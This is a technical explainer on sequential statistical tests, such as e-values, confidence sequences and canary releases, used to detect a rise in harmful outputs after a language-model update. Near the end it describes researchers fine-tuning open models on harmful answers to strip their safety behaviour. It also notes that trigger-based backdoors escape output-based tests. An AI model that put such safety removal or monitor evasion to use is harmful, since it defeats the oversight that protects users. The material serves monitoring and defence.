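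If the developer can calculate these terms, they can use a lower threshold. For the bet on a doubling, a threshold of 80 still keeps the false-alarm probability just under 1%, however long monitoring lasts, and the alarm comes about 6,000 outputs earlier, or nearly an hour and a half. Because an incident always increases the fortune, a false alarm is most likely when the rate stays at the baseline, so the probability also stays under 1% at any lower rate. The threshold of 100 works for every bet, but the developer would have to recalculate the lower one for each.

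De la Peña and colleagues find a larger gain when the tester agrees to stop by a fixed time. They test whether a coin lands heads 60% of the time instead of 50%, with a 5% limit on false alarms and at most 150 tosses. The usual threshold of 20 gives a false-alarm probability of 3% and detects the biased coin 64% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 13.2 raises these figures to 5% and 71%. The lower threshold's guarantee ends at toss 150, so it would suit a trial period with a firm end date better than open-ended monitoring.

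The slack comes from the particular e-process, not from e-processes in general. Ram and Ramdas point out that every sequential test with a false-alarm limit of α is equivalent to some e-process with a threshold of 1/α. For example, the planned one-day test is equivalent to a ticket that pays 100 units for 19 or more incidents and nothing for fewer. This ticket loses no power, but a developer who finds 18 incidents is left with nothing and can't continue betting.

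### From Ville to e-values

The inequality is named after Jean Ville, who brought martingales into probability theory in 1939. According to Ramdas and Wang, he wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of random sequences, not to test hypotheses from data. He showed that for any event of probability zero, there is a betting strategy whose fortune grows without limit if the event happens. Wald's likelihood ratio was also a martingale, although Wald didn't originally describe it that way.

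Robbins came closest to the modern purpose. In the late 1960s, he and Donald Darling developed confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at all times. Robbins also worked on "power-one" tests, which are certain to detect a real effect eventually but have a limited chance of ever raising a false alarm. He focused on tests and intervals with a fixed error limit, whereas researchers who use e-values treat the fortune as evidence even without a threshold. Ramdas and colleagues say these ideas remained a niche until about 2017.

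Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer rebuilt probability theory around betting games, first in a 1993 paper by Vovk and then in their 2001 book. Between 2018 and 2020, groups around Vovk, Shafer, Peter Grünwald, Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang independently published closely related methods under different names. The five agreed on the name "e-value" in a 2020 video call, after the field had considered alternatives such as "s-value" (for safe) and "b-value" (for bet). They later discovered that the name was already in use. Biologists use "E-value" for the number of chance matches expected in a search of a genetic database, so small values are the significant ones. Epidemiologists use it for how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an observed effect.

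## How do you test for a rise whose size you do not know?

The e-process in the running example is a bet that an update has doubled the incident rate. Suppose the update has instead raised it by 25%, from 10 incidents per 100,000 outputs to 12.5. On an average day, the incidents multiply the gambler's fortune by about 5,800 and the harmless outputs divide it by about 22,000, so the fortune shrinks by roughly three quarters a day even though the rate has risen. It has a 14% chance of ever reaching 100, mostly through early luck, which leaves an 86% chance that the developer never gets an alarm.

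### When a bet on a real rise loses money

Suppose the true rate is c times the baseline and the gambler bets that it is m times the baseline. Each incident adds ln m to the logarithm of the fortune, and each harmless output subtracts about p<sub>0</sub>(m − 1). A share cp<sub>0</sub> of outputs are incidents, so the growth rate is approximately

p<sub>0</sub> × (c ln m − (m − 1))

This is positive only if c is greater than (m − 1)/ln m. For a bet on a doubling, the break-even point is 1/ln 2, or 1.44 times the baseline, as in Wald's test. For a bet on a fivefold rise, it is 2.49 times the baseline, so the e-value tends to shrink even if the rate has doubled. With a bet on a 25% rise, the e-value tends to grow whenever the rate has risen by more than 12%, but it grows slowly. After a fivefold rise, it takes about 53,000 outputs, or 13 hours, to reach 100, whereas a bet on a fivefold rise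 would take less than three hours.

Simulated clinical trials show the same pattern. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulate a treatment that raises the response rate from 30% to 45%, with 200 patients in each group. The best fixed bet is 31% of the fortune on each pair of patients, which detects the effect 72% of the time. Betting 50% lowers the detection rate to 59%, and betting 10% lowers it to 12%.

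For a given c, the growth rate is highest when m equals c, so the best bet is the likelihood ratio for the true rate. Statisticians call it log-optimal because it maximises the expected logarithm of the fortune. Each bet multiplies the fortune, so the average logarithm determines long-run growth. Maximising the expected fortune itself would be a mistake. If the rate has doubled, a gambler who stakes everything on the next output being harmful doubles the expected fortune but has a 99.98% chance of losing it all.

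The number of outputs needed for an alarm is roughly ln(1/α) divided by the growth rate. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) notes that, to a first approximation when α is small, no test with the same false-alarm limit can raise an alarm with fewer outputs. But the log-optimal bet requires knowing the true rate, so the developer needs a substitute.

### Splitting the stake

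The simplest method is to divide the initial unit among several gamblers who bet on rises of different sizes. For example, five gamblers could each start with 0.2 units and bet on rises to 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 5 times the baseline. Their combined fortune is the average of five e-processes, which is also an e-process because fair games played side by side are still fair. The developer raises the alarm when the total reaches 100.

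The total is always at least a fifth of what the best of the five bets would have earned with the whole unit. Splitting the unit therefore lowers the logarithm of the fortune by at most ln 5, or 1.61, however long monitoring lasts. For a doubling, the logarithm has to grow by at most ln 500 instead of ln 100, which raises the expected number of outputs from 119,000 to at most 161,000. Because the neighbouring bets also make money, the total reaches 100 a little sooner, after about 152,000 outputs if incidents arrive at exactly the doubled rate.

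The table shows the expected number of outputs before an alarm, ignoring overshoot.

| True rate, relative to baseline | Bet on the true rate | Bet on a doubling | Five-way split, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1,592,000 | usually no alarm | 2,148,000 |
| 1.5 times | 426,000 | 1,159,000 | 574,000 |
| 2 times | 119,000 | 119,000 | 161,000 |
| 3 times | 36,000 | 43,000 | 48,000 |
| 5 times | 11,000 | 19,000 | 15,000 |

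If the rate has doubled or tripled, the split takes at most ten hours longer than a bet on a doubling, but it also catches a 25% rise in about three weeks. The gaps between the five sizes hardly matter. For example, if the rate is 1.75 times the baseline, the bet on a doubling still grows 93% as fast as the best possible bet. But all five bets shrink on average when the rise is below 12%, so the split may never detect a rise that small.

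A continuous spread of bets closes this gap. Johari and colleagues use one in their mixture sequential probability ratio test for A/B tests, which spreads the stake over all possible differences between the two versions according to a bell curve. The test is certain to detect any real difference eventually. Users see the result as an "always valid" p-value, based on the highest fortune so far. In January 2015, the method went live on a commercial platform with thousands of clients. The width of the bell curve mattered little in simulations. An error of a factor of 10 in the width lengthened the average test by less than 5%, and an error of a factor of 1,000 doubled it.

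### Learning the bet from past outputs

The other substitute is to re-estimate the incident rate before each output, using the labels so far, and bet as if the estimate were correct. To avoid extreme bets after the first few labels, the gambler can start with an imaginary record of 10 incidents in 100,000 outputs. If the first day then has 20 real incidents in 100,000 outputs, the estimate at the start of day two is 30 in 200,000, and the next bet is on a 1.5-fold rise. If the estimate is below the baseline, the gambler bets nothing, because a bet on a fall could raise an alarm about a model that has improved.

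Turner and Grünwald (2022) use this approach in *Exact Anytime-valid Confidence Intervals for Contingency Tables and Beyond* to compare two streams of yes/no data. The false-alarm guarantee holds for any estimation method that uses only earlier data, but a bad estimate makes the test slower to detect a rise.

Having to learn the size of the rise weakens a test at the start, though. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) gives an example with 100 normally distributed observations. A sequential test designed for the true effect detects it 79% of the time, while one that has to learn the effect from the data detects it 47% of the time. For yes/no data, Saha and Ramdas's bound on the average loss in log e-value from learning is ln(n + 1) after n observations. After 119,000 outputs that is 11.7, seven times the loss from the five-way split. Their bound covers every rate from 0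 to 100%, whereas the split uses the developer's knowledge that incidents are rare, so the split looks like the better choice for this problem. A developer who wants both can give each half the stake and lose at most ln 2.

### Why the current data cannot choose the current bet

A bet is valid only if the size of the rise is chosen before the day's incidents are counted. With 14 incidents on day one, a bet on a doubling has shrunk to 0.74, while a bet on a 1.4-fold rise, the size that fits best, would have grown to 2.0. Reporting the 2.0 would overstate the evidence, because the 1.4 was chosen to fit the same count used to test it.

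A gambler who chooses a bet in hindsight can always choose not to have bet, so the reported fortune never falls below 1 and is sometimes higher. Its expected value is therefore above 1 even if nothing has changed, so it is not an e-value. When there are many incidents, the logarithm of the hindsight fortune is approximately Z<sub>n</sub>²/2, where Z<sub>n</sub> is the standardised surplus of incidents. The fortune then reaches 100 when Z<sub>n</sub> exceeds about 3.03, and Robbins showed that this will eventually happen by chance, so betting in hindsight is a form of peeking. The split avoids this because it divides the starting money among all five bets in advance.

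### Confidence sequences

The developer can also estimate how high the rate is by running a separate game for every possible rate q, in which the gambler bets against the claim that the true rate is exactly q. When the gambler's fortune in a game reaches 1/α, the developer rules out that game's rate. The remaining rates form an interval, and the series of these intervals over time is called a confidence sequence.

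Running a huge number of tests does not add to the chance of error here, because only the game against the true rate can cause a mistake. By Ville's inequality, the fortune in that game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so there is at least a 99% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate.

The next table shows what a dashboard would display if the rate had doubled and exactly 20 incidents arrived each day. The bets in these games are spread over all rates according to an exponential distribution with its mean at the baseline, which puts more of the stake on low rates.

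| Day | Incidents so far | 99% confidence sequence, per 100,000 | Ordinary 99% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.9 to 40.7 | 10.4 to 34.7 |
| 2 | 40 | 10.5 to 34.1 | 12.8 to 29.7 |
| 7 | 140 | 14.2 to 27.3 | 15.9 to 24.8 |
| 30 | 600 | 16.9 to 23.5 | 18.0 to 22.2 |

The developer raises an alarm when the lower limit rises above the baseline of 10, which happens during day two. The interval also shows how large the rise might be, and unlike the raw count, it remains valid at the moment of the alarm. When the upper limit falls below 20, the developer can rule out a doubling. This happens shortly after the end of day two if the update changed nothing and incidents stay at ten a day. While the interval contains both 10 and 20, the developer can't draw either conclusion.

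The confidence sequence is 35% to 60% wider than the ordinary intervals. Each ordinary interval has a 99% chance of containing the true rate on a day chosen in advance, but the chance that all of them do shrinks as the number of intervals grows. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with no true difference, in which stopping as soon as a 95% interval rose above zero gave a false positive 16.4% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single planned look.

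These intervals assume that the rate stays constant. In many versions, a rate that has been ruled out stays out, so the interval can only shrink. If the true rate then changes, the interval may eventually exclude every rate. An empty interval is a sign that the rate has changed or that the interval wrongly excluded a constant true rate, which has at most a 1% chance of happening.

### A few planned looks

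Clinical trials usually rely on group-sequential tests, with a few planned looks and a fixed maximum sample size. Pocock's version applies the same threshold at every look, stricter than that of a single test. The O'Brien–Fleming version starts with a very high threshold and lowers it over time. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trial with 20 looks, the O'Brien–Fleming threshold falls from 9.6 standard deviations at the first look to 2.1 at the last, close to the 1.96 of a single test. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, uses a formula chosen in advance to set how much of the false-alarm limit the analyst may have used by each stage of the trial. This lets the dates of the looks change, but the analyst still has to plan the total sample.

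In the running example, the developer could plan two looks and raise the alarm if incidents reach 21 on day one or 32 in total by the end of day two. The false-alarm probability is just under 1%. If the rate has doubled, this plan detects the rise within two days 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the e-process that bets on a doubling and about 75% for the five-way split.

Published simulations also favour planned looks.

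| Simulation | Power with planned looks | Power of anytime-valid methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 5 looks | 87% | 69% |
| Sokolova and Sokolov, 20 looks | 86% | 72% |
| Spotify, 14 looks, up to 500 users per group | 90–93% | 67–72% |
| Schultzberg and Frånberg, up to 1,000 users per group | 99.6% | 94–96% |

The third row comes from Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, which explains why the company uses group-sequential tests. The fourth comes from *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* by Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), who also work at Spotify. In their simulation, the anytime-valid methods checked the data after every pair of users, while the planned test checked it 14 times. The effect is the same size in both Spotify simulations, so the gap probably narrows because every method misses the effect less often with twice as much data. In the larger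 simulation, the anytime-valid methods also stopped slightly earlier when they detected the effect, after about 400 users per group instead of 430.

Sokolova and Sokolov also report that the group-sequential test's power falls to 10% when the analyst checks after every pair of patients. I wouldn't rely on that figure. Their test had a false-positive rate of 4.3% in that simulation instead of the intended 2.5%, so something probably went wrong with the calibration. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Silva and Kulldorff's result, cited in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), that for every group-sequential test there is a continuous one that can stop sooner.

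Much of the loss of power comes from monitoring without an end date, not from frequent checking. Koning and van Meer show that any test with a planned end can become anytime-valid up to that point without losing power. The analyst tracks the probability that the final test will reject the null hypothesis, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true. In the planned one-day test with a threshold of 19 incidents, this probability reaches 100% as soon as the 19th incident arrives. If that happens at noon, the developer can raise the alarm then, and the false-alarm probability stays at 0.7%.

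Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, stop even earlier, once this probability is high enough. They estimate that their method's maximum sample is only about 2% larger than the original test's, whereas existing anytime-valid methods often need nearly double the original. But their guarantee also covers only the planned sample.

Planned looks are therefore the better choice for a trial period with a firm end date, especially if labels arrive in daily batches and the developer can tolerate a day's delay. They work poorly for open-ended monitoring. In Spotify's simulations, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 7 or 8% when more data arrived than planned. In the running example, the two-day plan detects a 25% rise only about 10% of the time, and by the end it has used nearly all of its error budget. It also takes a full day to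 report a fivefold rise, which the five-way split would detect in less than four hours.

### Bayesian monitoring

Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability for each possible rate before seeing the data, and update it as outputs arrive. Whether this makes peeking harmless, as people often say, depends on the stopping rule. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulate a common default on commercial platforms, which starts with a flat prior and stops when the probability that the new version is better exceeds 95%. This rule is mathematically the same as peeking at a p-value, and it gave false positives 30% of the time.

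Stopping when the Bayes factor reaches a set threshold controls false alarms. The Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio averaged over the prior, so the five-way split is a Bayes factor with a prior that gives each of the five rises a probability of 20%. A threshold of 20 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, and Schultzberg and Frånberg found rates below 2% at that threshold for both priors they tried. A poor prior delays the alarm, but the limit on false alarms still holds. In 2026, Spotify knew of no commercial platform that offered this rule.

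A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the update made things worse, which is what most people want to know. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Deng and colleagues that the posterior odds can be interpreted the same way however the analyst decides when to stop. But their accuracy depends on the prior. If one update in ten doubles the incident rate and the rest change nothing, a likelihood ratio of 100 means a 92% chance that the rate has doubled. If only one in a hundred doubles it, the same ratio means a chance of about 50%.

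## How do you compare the new model with the old one?

Every calculation so far has treated the old model's incident rate as known, but in practice the developer has to measure it. They can count incidents in traffic from before the update, split traffic randomly between the two models, or give both models the same prompts. The choice affects how many outputs the judge has to grade and how many users use the new model before the developer can tell whether it causes more incidents.

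### Past traffic

Old logs are the easiest baseline to get because the developer already has them, but treating an estimate from them as exact can make false alarms more likely. Suppose the old model's true rate is 12 per 100,000, the logs show 10, and the update changes nothing. The open-ended bet on a doubling then has an 8% chance of raising a false alarm, compared with 0.8% if the baseline were right. (Ignoring overshoot, the figures are 9% and 1%.) More sensitive tests do worse. The five-way split includes a bet on a 25% rise, which makes money in the long run whenever the true rate is above 11.2 per 100,000. Since the true rate here is 12, the split is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

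Errors of this size are common. A model with a true rate of 12 produces 10 or fewer incidents in a day's grading 35% of the time. If the true rate is 10 and the developer takes the baseline from a single day of logs, the chance of a false alarm, averaged over that day's possible counts, is about 23%. Ten days of logs reduce it to about 2%, which is still twice the limit. Grading more of the new model's outputs doesn't help, because the error is in the old model's rate.

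### Allowing for error in the baseline

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, allow for error in both rates. Their method works for any bounded loss. Here an incident is a loss of 1 and a harmless output a loss of 0, so the average loss, or risk, is the incident rate. The developer

- calculates an upper bound U on the old rate, which has a probability of at most δ<sub>S</sub> of being too low
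- updates a lower bound L<sub>t</sub> on the new rate after every output, using a confidence sequence that has a probability of at most δ<sub>T</sub> of ever being too high
- raises the alarm when L<sub>t</sub> exceeds U + ε, where ε is a rise the developer is willing to tolerate

If the new rate is at most ε above the old one, a false alarm requires either U to be too low or L<sub>t</sub> to be too high at some point, so its probability is at most δ<sub>S</sub> + δ<sub>T</sub>. Podkopaev and Ramdas usually give each half of the error budget, which is 0.5% here.

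The table shows the effect of this when the old rate is 10, the rate in the logs is also exactly 10, and the update doubles the rate to 20. The figures don't include a tolerance yet, assume the bet is on the true new rate, and ignore overshoot.

| Old outputs graded | Upper bound on the old rate, per 100,000 | New outputs needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (1 day) | 21.4 | usually no alarm |
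| 1,000,000 (10 days) | 12.9 | 315,000 |
| 3,000,000 (30 days) | 11.6 | 212,000 |
| 10,000,000 (100 days) | 10.8 | 172,000 |
| Rate known exactly | 10 | 119,000 |

One day of logs from the old model can't rule out an old rate of 20, so no amount of data from the new model will reliably show that a rate of 20 is a rise. With a month of logs from the old model, the test raises an alarm after about two days.

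The tolerance ε allows for rises too small to act on. Without it, a sensitive enough test will eventually raise an alarm about a rise of 1%. Podkopaev and Ramdas also give a relative version, which raises the alarm when L<sub>t</sub> exceeds (1 + ε)U. This suits rare incidents better, since "20% more than before" is easier to judge than "two more per 100,000". But with a month of logs, a 20% tolerance means the test must show that the new rate is above 13.9, and the alarm for a doubling then takes 452,000 outputs instead of 212,000.

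The type of bound matters a lot when incidents are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard choice, doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. With 3,000,000 old outputs, it would put the upper bound about 94 per 100,000 above the estimate, while the exact bound in the table is 1.6 per 100,000 above it. Podkopaev and Ramdas found the same pattern at much higher error rates, where bounds that adapt to the variance detected harmful shifts more often and sooner.

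Their experiments used classifiers, not chatbots. In one simulation, they measured the old error rate on 1,000 examples, changed the mix of two overlapping classes, and then used up to 2,000 new examples to test whether the error rate had risen by more than five percentage points. They also gave distorted images of handwritten digits to a small network trained on clean ones. Clean images set off no alarm. The only distortion that consistently harmed the network's performance was shifting the digits sideways or up and down, although it looks the mildest to people. With photographs, only the heaviest of three levels of fog consistently made the model's predictions less reliable than the tolerance allowed.

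These results support testing for harm rather than for change in general. Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried tests for any change within a stream of data. These tests reacted similarly to harmless and harmful drift, and they detected nothing when the data had already shifted before the first observation. After a model update, all the new model's outputs likewise come after the change, so the developer needs a baseline from outside the stream.

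One version of the method also allows the new rate to drift. It tests the average rate since the update, so the rate can rise above the limit at night, for example, as long as the running average stays below it. The simple bet on incidents requires the rate itself to stay below the limit at all times. The outputs still have to be independent, so incidents that arrive in pairs remain a problem. The method also needs true labels, and a judge's labels are sometimes wrong.

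None of this helps if users change, because the upper bound allows for sampling error in the logs but not for the kind of drift that Williams and colleagues saw while a single model was in use. Suppose a news event brings in riskier prompts, so that either model would now produce 15 incidents per 100,000. If the event's effect lasts, the chance of a false alarm is almost 60% with a month of logs and a limit of 11.6.

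### Running both models at once

The remedy is a canary release, which sends a small random share of traffic to the new version while the rest stays on the old one. Software companies such as Netflix routinely test updates this way. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* explains why this works with an example from Wald. To find out whether a modification makes a gun more accurate, testers fire the original and the modified gun at the same moment. Gusts of wind change the chance of a hit from shot to shot but affect both guns equally.

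The test looks only at incidents and asks which model each one came from. Let ρ be the new model's share of graded outputs, and suppose its incident rate is c times the old model's. The probability that the next incident comes from the new model is

ρc / (ρc + 1 − ρ)

The old model's rate doesn't appear in this formula. If riskier prompts triple both models' rates for an afternoon, incidents arrive three times as fast but divide between the models in the same proportion. If the update changed nothing, c is 1 and the probability is ρ, so the developer no longer needs to know a baseline rate, only how the graded outputs are divided between the models.

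The bet is now like one on a biased coin. If the outputs are split evenly between the models and the new model's incident rate is double the old one's, two in three incidents come from the new model, compared with one in two if the rates are equal. A gambler who bets on a doubling multiplies the fortune by 4/3 when an incident comes from the new model and by 2/3 when it comes from the old one. Turning one unit into 100 takes about 81 incidents on average. At an average rate of 15 per 100,000 across the two models, that means 542,000 graded outputs, half of them from each. This is over four times the 119,000 needed with a known baseline, partly because the old model must be graded again and partly because its rate is uncertain.

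The share ρ has to be right. Suppose the developer believes that 5% of graded outputs come from the new model, but a routing fault makes it 6%. More incidents then come from the new model even if it is no worse, and the chance of a false alarm rises to about one in ten. Researchers who run online experiments call such a discrepancy a sample ratio mismatch. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* cites one case in which faulty code assigned users incorrectly and another in which data cleaning removed users from one group based on their behavior. The same kind of sequential test can check the split. This check uses every graded output, not only incidents, so a test that bets on 6% would detect the fault after about 4,600 outputs, or little more than an hour of grading.

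### How large should the canary be?

A smaller canary exposes fewer users to a bad model at any one time, but it produces evidence more slowly. The next table assumes that the product generates 10 million outputs a day, that the judge grades 100,000 of them, and that the update has doubled the rate of harmful outputs. The last column counts the incidents that would not have happened with the old model.

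| Set-up | Graded outputs needed | Of which from the new model | Days | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, a month of logs | 212,000 | 212,000 | 2.1 | 2,120 |
| 50% canary | 542,000 | 271,000 | 5.4 | 2,710 |
| 20% canary | 788,000 | 158,000 | 7.9 | 1,580 |
| 5% canary | 2,546,000 | 127,000 | 25 | 1,270 |
| 5% canary, half the grading spent on it | 542,000 | 271,000 | 5.4 | 271 |

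With a 5% canary, the test needs 127,000 outputs from the new model. That is only slightly more than the 119,000 it would need if the old model's rate were known, because the 2.4 million outputs from the old model give a precise estimate of its rate. However, this split requires nearly five times as much grading as an even split, and the doubled rate persists for 25 days.

The last row avoids most of this trade-off. The test depends on the new model's share of *graded* outputs, which can differ from its share of traffic. The developer can send 5% of traffic to the new model and still spend half the grading on it, by grading one in ten of its outputs and one in 190 of the old model's. The alarm then comes as soon as with a 50% canary, and users encounter a tenth as many extra incidents. Even a 1% canary would supply enough outputs for this. The sampling rates have to be constant, or at least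 known, so that ρ is correct at every moment. A very small canary also contains few users, so one user who repeatedly elicits harmful outputs affects the result more.

Grading equal numbers of outputs from the old and new models is close to ideal here. If the rate of harmful outputs doubles, the test detects the rise fastest when 47% of the graded outputs come from the new model.

### Exact tests for two proportions

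The two-stream test ignores harmless outputs. Turner, Ly and Grünwald (2022), in *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping*, use all of them. They group the outputs into blocks with a fixed number from each model, for example one and one, or 19 old and one new for a 5% canary. Before each block, the developer guesses the old model's rate, p<sub>a</sub>, and the new model's, p<sub>b</sub>. Let p<sub>0</sub> be the average of the two guesses, weighted by the numbers in the block. The e-value for the block is

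(probability of the block if the rates are p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>b</sub>) / (probability of the block if both rates are p<sub>0</sub>)

Under the null hypothesis, both models have the same rate p, which can be anything. This likelihood ratio is an e-value for every p, although a likelihood ratio against one particular rate is not usually an e-value for all the others. Let u be the expected multiplier for an output from the old model and v for one from the new model, when both have rate p. Because p<sub>0</sub> is the weighted average of the guesses, the weighted average of u and v is exactly 1, whatever p is. The block's expected value is the product of all its u's and v's. Positive numbers whose average is 1 have a product of at most 1, so the block's expected value is at most 1.

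Since this works for every p, the shared rate can change between blocks without affecting the guarantee. Turner and colleagues also prove that if the guesses are right, no other e-value for the block grows faster. In the running example, with one output from each model, an incident from the new model multiplies the fortune by 4/3 and one from the old model by 2/3, while a pair of harmless outputs leaves it almost unchanged. The exact test and the two-stream test are therefore nearly the same for incidents this rare, but they differ more when events are common.

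The guesses can come from earlier blocks. Turner and colleagues compare their method with Fisher's exact test, the standard single-look test for two proportions, at a 5% limit on false alarms and 80% power. Without prior knowledge of the rates, their test stopped on average after about as many observations as Fisher's test requires in advance. When it was correctly told the smallest difference that matters, it stopped considerably earlier on average. Some runs, however, last much longer than the average.

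Turner and colleagues applied the test to a rare and serious harm, stillbirth, using a Swedish trial that compared inducing labour at 41 weeks with inducing it at 42. The trial stopped early after six stillbirths among 1,379 women in the later group and none among 1,381 in the earlier one. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1.5%, but that assumes the researchers had planned these group sizes, which they hadn't. Turner and colleagues didn't have the order of the births, so they simulated 1,000 possible orders, and they took their guesses for the two rates from earlier studies. In all 1,000 simulations, the e-value reached 20, the threshold for a 5% limit, before the sixth stillbirth. With those guesses, each stillbirth in the later group multiplies the e-value by about 1.94, so five of them bring it to 27.

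This test uses old data only to choose the bet, so an error in the historical rate delays detection, whereas in a comparison with past traffic it causes false alarms.

### How much worse, and for whom?

Turner and Grünwald extend the exact test to null hypotheses in which the rates differ by a given amount or ratio. This lets the developer set a tolerance without a separate bound on the old rate, for example by testing whether the new rate is more than 1.2 times the old one. With an even split, up to 54.5% of incidents can then come from the new model under the null hypothesis, and detecting a doubling takes about a million graded outputs instead of 542,000.

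The extended test also gives a 99% confidence sequence for the relative risk, the new model's incident rate divided by the old model's. Suppose grading is split evenly between the two models and the incidents divide exactly two to one, as a doubled rate predicts. If the developer spreads the stake evenly over all possible splits of the incidents, the interval runs from 1.07 to 3.9 after ten days (100 incidents from the new model and 50 from the old) and from 1.4 to 3.0 after thirty. These intervals are wide, but changes in traffic that affect both models do not distort them.

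A single ratio can hide opposite changes in different parts of the traffic. Suppose conversations about medication make up a tenth of the traffic but produce half of all incidents. If an update doubles the incident rate there and halves it everywhere else, the overall rate rises by only 25%. With traffic split evenly between the two models, a test would take about 66 days to detect that rise, even if the bets used exactly the right ratio. A test on the medication conversations alone would detect the doubling in 11 days.

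Turner and Grünwald (2023), in *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data*, give ways to run such tests without knowing in advance which segment to watch. The developer keeps a separate e-process for each segment and either multiplies or averages them. Multiplying works well if harmful outputs rise in every segment, but segments without a rise lower the product. Averaging suits a rise confined to one segment. With ten segments, averaging would detect the rise in medication conversations after about 16 days. In Turner and Grünwald's simulation with three groups whose rates changed by different amounts and in different directions, every method that separated the groups had more power than the pooled test.

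### The same prompts through both models

A developer can also compare the models before releasing the new one by giving both the same prompts, as OpenAI does in its simulated deployments. The mix of prompts is then identical, and pairing the two models' responses to each prompt can greatly reduce the grading needed.

The gambler bets only on prompts where exactly one model's output is harmful. If both outputs are harmful, or neither is, the gambler's fortune stays the same. If the update hasn't raised the rate of harmful outputs, the new model produces the harmful one in at most half of the cases the gambler bets on, however similar the two models' answers are. Wald proposed a test of this form in 1947. Turner and colleagues found it slower than their own for independent groups, but the difference is negligible when harmful outputs are this rare, and Wald's test remains valid for paired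 outputs.

Pairing saves more grading when more of the same prompts cause incidents in both models. If the rate has doubled and none of the old model's incidents recur in the new one, the test needs 271,000 prompts, or 542,000 graded outputs, the same as an evenly split canary. If half of them recur, it needs 352,000 graded outputs. If all of them recur, the new model produces the harmful output in every disagreement, so seven disagreements are enough and the test needs about 140,000 graded outputs.

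The last case is unrealistic because chatbots answer with some randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the same version of a model gave a different answer to 2.8% or 7.0% of questions when asked again. For the same reason, counting how often the two models differ isn't enough. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes measuring the share of requests on which successive versions choose a different type of response, such as answering or refusing. This measure is useful for finding requests to inspect, but it treats improvements and regressions alike and misses changes in content when both versions answer. If a model gave a different answer to 2.8% of live prompts when asked again, there would be 2,800 differences per 100,000 prompts before any update, compared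 with the ten extra incidents that the developer is looking for.

Fixed prompts also suit companies that build products on another provider's model and can't keep the old version running. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 under the same model name two months apart and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) presents a system that repeatedly sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider's model and accumulates e-values against the hypothesis that the model's behaviour is unchanged.

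### Learning what to bet on

So far the judge has given each output a yes or a no. Many classifiers return a score instead, and Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a paired test that uses it. Both models answer the same prompt, and a scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ then converts the scores into a bet, and the fortune is multiplied by

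(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e<sup>ε</sup>

The network's output is always between −½ and ½, so the fortune can't become negative. After each batch, the network trains on all the scores so far to find the bet that would have made the fortune grow fastest, then applies it to the next batch.

The tolerance ε is the largest distance allowed between the two score distributions. Richter and colleagues define this distance as the largest average difference φ(old score) − φ(new score) that any network of the chosen type can achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e<sup>ε</sup>, which is never more than 1.

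In the main experiment, they trained three small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) on 50,000 harmful answers to remove their safety behaviour, saving ten versions of each during training. They compared each version with the original, using prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, a 5% limit on false alarms and no tolerance. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered versions nearly 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original model with itself, the false positive rate stayed below 4%. They repeated that comparison only 24 times, which is too few to measure such a low rate well, but the 5% limit follows from Ville's inequality.

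A second experiment shows why the tolerance is useful. Changing only the settings that control a model's randomness produced a distance of about 0.004 from the original Llama. Richter and colleagues used this distance as ε so that the test would ignore differences of that size. They then trained five copies of Llama on unrelated tasks. Toxicity rose, and the test still detected all five copies. One copy, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a version deliberately made less likely to refuse.

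However, the tolerance is hard to interpret. A developer can explain what 20% more incidents would mean, but not what a distance of 0.004 would mean. The estimated distance also depends on the network and the amount of training data, and for the more heavily altered models it kept growing until the prompts ran out. The test detects differences in either direction. In another experiment, it raised an alarm after about 100 prompts because a second model translated better than Llama. A developer who wants alarms only for harm would have to restrict the network to bets on higher scores.

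The most attractive part of these results is how few prompts the test needed, but that probably won't hold for rare incidents. The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, the prompts invited toxicity, and the training had changed behaviour broadly. At a rate of 20 incidents per 100,000 prompts, 2,000 ordinary prompts would produce no incidents 67% of the time. A continuous score may still help if near misses become more common along with real incidents. Richter and colleagues also say that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as backdoors, where a model misbehaves only in response to a particular trigger. If the trigger isn't among the prompts, no statistical method can distinguish the two models from their outputs.

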